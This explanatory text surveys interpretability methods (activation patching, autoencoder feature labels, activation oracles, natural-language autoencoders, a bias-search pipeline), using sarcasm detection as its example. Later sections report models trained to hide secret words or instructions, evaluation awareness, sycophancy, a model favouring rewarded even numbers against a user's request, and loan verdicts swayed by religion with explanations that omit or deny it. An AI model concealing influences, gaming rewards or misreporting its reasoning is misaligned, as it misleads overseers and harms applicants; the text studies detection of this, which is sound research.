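Patching or steering a model requires access to its internal values, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models. The largest open models need more hardware than many universities have. NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric deal with this hardware problem. NNsight is a free Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values while it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open models on shared computers.

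A researcher can develop a patching experiment on a small model at home, then send the same code to the service to run on a much larger one. Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, so they don't each have to pay for the hardware. The service doesn't reduce the number of runs, though, so patching every head over thousands of posts would still take a lot of computation. It would help to estimate the effects first and patch only the most promising components.

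### Why sarcasm is harder to trace than arithmetic

The evidence for sarcasm is more spread out than the information in "36 + 59", which is in two numbers at known positions. After the model has read "late", the hidden states at "again", "Best", "airline" and "ever" may each carry part of the information about the delay. Copying any one of them might have an effect of only 0.1, while copying all of them together might have an effect of 0.9. Testing one component at a time would then miss most of the process, and testing every combination would take far too many runs.

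Patching can also reveal only the influence of what differs between the two texts. Both airline posts contain "Best airline ever", so this pair can't show how much the phrase contributes. If the phrase alone decided the verdict, the model would answer "yes" to both posts, leaving no gap to explain. To test the phrase, researchers would need another pair, such as "Best airline ever" and "Good airline" after the same delay, and they would need further pairs for every other cue they suspect.

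A short program can produce any number of such pairs for addition, but for sarcasm people have to write them and check that the change hasn't altered anything else. Existing datasets help only a little. The plain rephrasings in *iSarcasm* usually change too many words for the positions to line up. The pairs in FLUTE are better suited to patching, but they mostly change the opinion word and leave the unpleasant situation unchanged, so they would reveal more about how the model uses cheerful words than about how it uses the situation.

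Researchers can use patching even when people disagree about whether a post is sarcastic, because it explains why the model gave its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. They need only two posts that the model judges differently. But the model's log-odds may be close to zero for posts that divide human readers, and the measured effect becomes unstable when the gap between the two posts is small. If the log-odds are +0.3 for one post and +0.1 for the other, a random shift of 0.2 in the patched run looks like an effect of 1. Researchers usually have to drop such pairs, so their results will mostly describe how models judge obvious sarcasm.

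## Using models to describe the insides of other models

Sparse autoencoders produce far more features than people can label. At a minute per feature, one person would need about a year of full-time work to label the 131,000 features of a typical autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 17 years to label the 2.1 million in OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, but Ronge and colleagues found that these labels can misdescribe the features.

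### Writing and scoring a description

The process usually has four steps:

1. Researchers run the target model on a large collection of texts and record where the feature is active.
2. They show another model the texts on which the feature was most active and ask for a short description.
3. They give a model only this description and some new texts, and it predicts which of them activate the feature.
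4. They compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, score the feature's interpretability by the share of correct predictions. If a feature is active in 10 of 20 new texts and the model predicts 17 of the 20 correctly, the score is 0.85. Always predicting "active" would score 0.5 on these texts. The mix of texts matters, because if only 2 of 100 texts activate the feature, always predicting "inactive" would score 0.98 regardless of the description.

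A high score also can't show whether a "sarcastic tone" feature responds to sarcasm or just to the words "Oh great", unless the new texts include sincere posts with those words.

### A GPT-2 feature for satire and sarcasm

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, includes one from layer 8 of GPT-2 small that two models described differently. GPT-3.5-turbo described it as "words related to satire, humor, sarcasm, and irony", and GPT-4o-mini as "elements of satire and humor in discussions or critiques". The first description implies that the feature responds to particular words, such as "irony" in a textbook. The second could also cover a satirical passage that contains no such words. Neither clearly implies that the feature will respond to the late-flight post.

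Neuronpedia also lists the words that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "rhetorical", "mockery", "understatement", "tone" and "irony". People use these words to discuss a remark, so the list fits the vocabulary reading better. But the list shows the feature's effect on the output, and Arad and colleagues found that the text that activates a feature often differs from the words it promotes.

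The feature is active on 1.154% of tokens, or about 1.5 tokens per 128-token passage. Words such as "satire" and "sarcasm" are surely much rarer than that in ordinary web text, so the feature must also respond to many other words, perhaps weakly. A description based on the texts where the feature is most active can miss most of this activity.

Four sentences would help to tell the two main possibilities apart:

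| Sentence | If it responds to sarcastic remarks | If it responds to words about sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty minutes late again. Best airline ever. | Active | Inactive |
| Thirty minutes early again. Best airline ever. | Inactive | Inactive |
| The lecture compares irony with satire. | Inactive | Active |
| Another lecture on irony. Just what I needed at 8 a.m. | Active | Active |

Researchers would need many sentences of each kind and should check where in each sentence the feature becomes active. A feature that responds to sarcasm should become active around "Best airline ever", when the praise follows the mention of a delay. If it is already active at "late", it may be responding to delays instead. A sincere sentence such as "The comedian made everyone laugh" would test whether the feature responds to humour in general.

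GPT-2 small is old and weak, so it may have no feature for sarcastic remarks. Running the same sentences through a model that can judge the posts correctly would be more informative.

### Whether well-described features are useful for steering

Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with better descriptions are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models with two to nine billion parameters, and gave each autoencoder an interpretability score and an AxBench steering score. They then compared every pair of autoencoders. A pair agrees if the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Without ties, the measure they used, Kendall's rank correlation, is

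τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

The result was 0.298, so about 65% of the 4,005 pairs agreed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A good interpretability score is therefore only a weak guide to steering.

The researchers next selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering was only 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Any remaining relationship is probably weak, but the result doesn't rule one out.

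Wang and colleagues report a 52.5% improvement over Arad and colleagues' way of selecting features. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Comparing the methods' average scores directly gives improvements of 13% to 41% across the three models.

The study compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show how well one feature's description predicts that feature's effect. It also measures effects on a model's writing rather than on its judgements, so researchers who find a well-described sarcasm feature still have to patch it and see whether the model's verdict changes.

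### Asking questions about hidden states

A feature description summarises many texts, but a user usually wants to know about one verdict. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024 to let people ask questions about the hidden states from a particular text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they made the training data. A proprietary language model wrote prompts designed to give the target model some property, along with questions and answers about that property. For example, a prompt might tell the target to talk like a pirate, and one of the questions might be about its tone. The researchers ran the target on each prompt, collected its hidden states, and trained a second model to answer the questions from those states.

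Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on more varied data. An *activation oracle* is a further-trained copy of the target that receives a question in words along with some of the target's hidden states. The researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add one hidden state at each. If *h* is the oracle's own hidden state at the placeholder and *v* is the one from the target, the new state is

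*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

This scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so that hidden states from different layers have a similar influence.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA questions about a model's instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a text's sentiment is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the hidden states came from. Examples of this last kind can be made from any text without human labels.

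Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hide information. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test involving hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. For models trained on facts about fictional people, the open-model oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly when the prompt gave only a person's name, and the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle answered 35%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

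### Reading the states or guessing from the text

An oracle could give the right answer about the late-flight post without detecting how the target judged it. The target's hidden states contain much of the post's wording, so the oracle could recover that wording, work out from it that the post is sarcastic, and report that conclusion as the target's. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) gives serious reason to doubt that descriptions of a model's hidden states reveal more than its input text does. The researchers tested readers trained on LatentQA with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The reader of Llama's hidden states answered 64% correctly on average, and so did an ordinary Llama model given the text and the question but no hidden states. For Ministral, the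 text alone did better, by 68% to 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate on most of the tasks.

The researchers then trained the target on invented biographies of invented people, so that the readers couldn't answer from the text alone. Given hidden states from prompts about these people, the readers scored zero on all six kinds of question. When the researchers taught the facts to the reader but not to the target, the LatentQA-trained reader gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because each kind of question had at most ten possible answers. But the target's hidden states couldn't have contained the facts, so the reader's answers must have come from elsewhere.

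The results for activation oracles are more encouraging, since they recovered some facts and secret words that were absent from the prompt. They can therefore use more than the text, but they may not do so when the text makes the answer obvious.

Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the target and the oracle disagree. For sarcasm, researchers could train a copy of the target to call every post containing "best … ever" sarcastic, and leave the oracle unchanged. They would then give the oracle the copy's hidden states for the early-flight post and ask how the copy judged it. The oracle should answer "sarcastic" if it reads the copy's judgement, but "sincere" if it relies on the text. For comparison, they would repeat the test with the original model's hidden states for the same post, where the right answer is "sincere".

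Researchers also need to control for the wording of the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, puts the two options in both orders, and compares the scores for the two answer words. Researchers could use the same method to ask whether a model takes a writer to be sarcastic or sincere.

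Comparing scores matters because an oracle may favour one answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles for Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But in random pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic example, the oracle leaned more towards "Yes" on the sycophantic one 83% of the time, so its scores contained information that its final answers didn't show.

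### Later oracles and text that has to rebuild the state

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and invented details when pressed. Bauer and colleagues partly blame the LatentQA questions, many of which ask for details that the hidden states may not contain.

To write better questions, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's hidden states on that part. This change raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and their full set of changes raised it to 0.435. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal.

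Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the words on which at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but this left fewer than a fifth of the cases. Agreement wouldn't reveal text inversion, though, because an oracle that judged the post for itself could give the same answer every time.

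More training on a concept doesn't necessarily make an oracle better at detecting it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to detect particular concepts after further training. An oracle's failure to mention sarcasm is therefore only weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. One model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers measure success as

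1 − (average squared error / variance of the hidden states),

which is 0 for always guessing the average state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions still contain many false details. Their broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their tests of what the descriptions reveal.

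The method's main advantage is that researchers can edit a description and test its effect. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions implying that even numbers earned a reward. When a user asked for an odd number, it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

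For the late-flight post, researchers could change "mocking the airline" to "grateful to the airline" in the description and steer the model in the same way. If the verdict changed to "no" and the model also became more likely to say the writer would recommend the airline, text inversion alone couldn't explain the result. The description would have captured something that influences how the model reads the post.

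### Searching for influences the model doesn't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use models to search for influences from the outside, without access to hidden states. Their automated pipeline looks for concepts that change a model's decisions but rarely appear as reasons in its chain of thought:

1. The pipeline sorts the inputs into ten groups and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the target's answers, and proposes concepts that might matter.
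2. For each concept, a model writes one version of an input that emphasises it and one that removes or reverses it. Another model rejects concepts whose edits change too much else.
3. The target judges both versions and writes its reasoning. The pipeline drops a concept if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changes go mainly in one direction. The pipeline adds more inputs in stages until the result is clear, further testing looks futile, or the inputs run out.

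The test is McNemar's. If *b* decisions change in one direction and *c* in the other, its usual form is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose adding exclamation marks to 1,000 posts changes 60 verdicts from "sincere" to "sarcastic" and 20 the other way. The effect is 4 percentage points and χ² is 20, which would almost never happen by chance. If the counts were 45 and 35, χ² would be 1.25, which often happens by chance. The χ² test therefore allows for verdicts that vary from run to run. The pitch experiment by Chen and colleagues did not allow for this.

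Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a job, approving loans and admitting students to university. They found that five models favoured female job candidates and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found influences that an earlier study of the same job applications had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. In the loan task, two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

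Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, with the explanation that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was high, and approved the other, with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 points, but the model's explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

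### How the pipeline limits false findings

Testing many concepts will produce some positive results by chance. The pipeline therefore divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts it tests, so each of 50 concepts would have to pass a 0.1% threshold. It also uses stricter thresholds in the early stages, because repeated testing makes chance positives more likely. The check on edit quality removed 42% of the proposed concepts.

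The researchers also planted influences in Gemma 3 27B by telling it to favour or disfavour certain concepts. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 influences that the model was told to hide, and correctly left out all 40 that it was told to state. This is good evidence that the pipeline can find hidden influences. But every case had a planted influence, so the test doesn't measure how often the pipeline reports one that doesn't exist. A third of the reported effects also have 95% intervals that include zero, which is another reason for caution.

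The model that checks the reasoning agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and its errors tended to make the pipeline miss influences rather than invent them. The checking model also counts a statement that a concept is "not a factor" as citing it, so the pipeline can discard cases in which a model denies an influence that affected its decision. This omission is more important because a false denial is more misleading than failing to mention the influence.

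### Running the search on sarcasm verdicts

To study sarcasm, researchers could give the pipeline a few thousand posts and ask the target for its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict on whether each post is sarcastic. The proposing model might suggest that superlatives, exclamation marks, hashtags, regional slang or signs of the writer's age affect the verdict. For each suggestion, the pipeline would then write two versions of every post that differ in that feature, and look for verdict changes that the reasoning doesn't explain.

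Edits to a post would be harder to control than edits to a loan application, where researchers can change an applicant's religion without changing their income. Adding exclamation marks can make a sincere post sound sarcastic to people too, so human readers would again have to judge both versions, without knowing which edit the researchers were testing. If only the model's judgements changed, the cue would look more like a shortcut.

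Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as mentioning a cue. If "best … ever" changes the verdict and the model cites "exaggerated praise", the explanation is partly right. Researchers could test the explanation by replacing the phrase with equally strong praise, such as "No airline has ever treated me better." The verdict should stay the same if the model responds to exaggeration, but might change if it responds to the specific phrase.

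Two controls would show how far to trust the results. Researchers could instruct a model to call posts containing "best … ever" sarcastic but not to mention the phrase, then check whether the pipeline finds the rule. They could also run the pipeline on two identical copies of each post. Any influence it reported would then be a false alarm.

The pipeline can test only concepts that a person or a model proposes. A model reading 30 posts would probably not suggest the low entropy that Mahato and colleagues describe, because predictable wording is hard to notice. If the target is an open model, its internal features could supply more candidates. Researchers could look for features that activate differently on posts the target calls sarcastic and posts it calls sincere, have a model describe them, and test each description by editing the posts.
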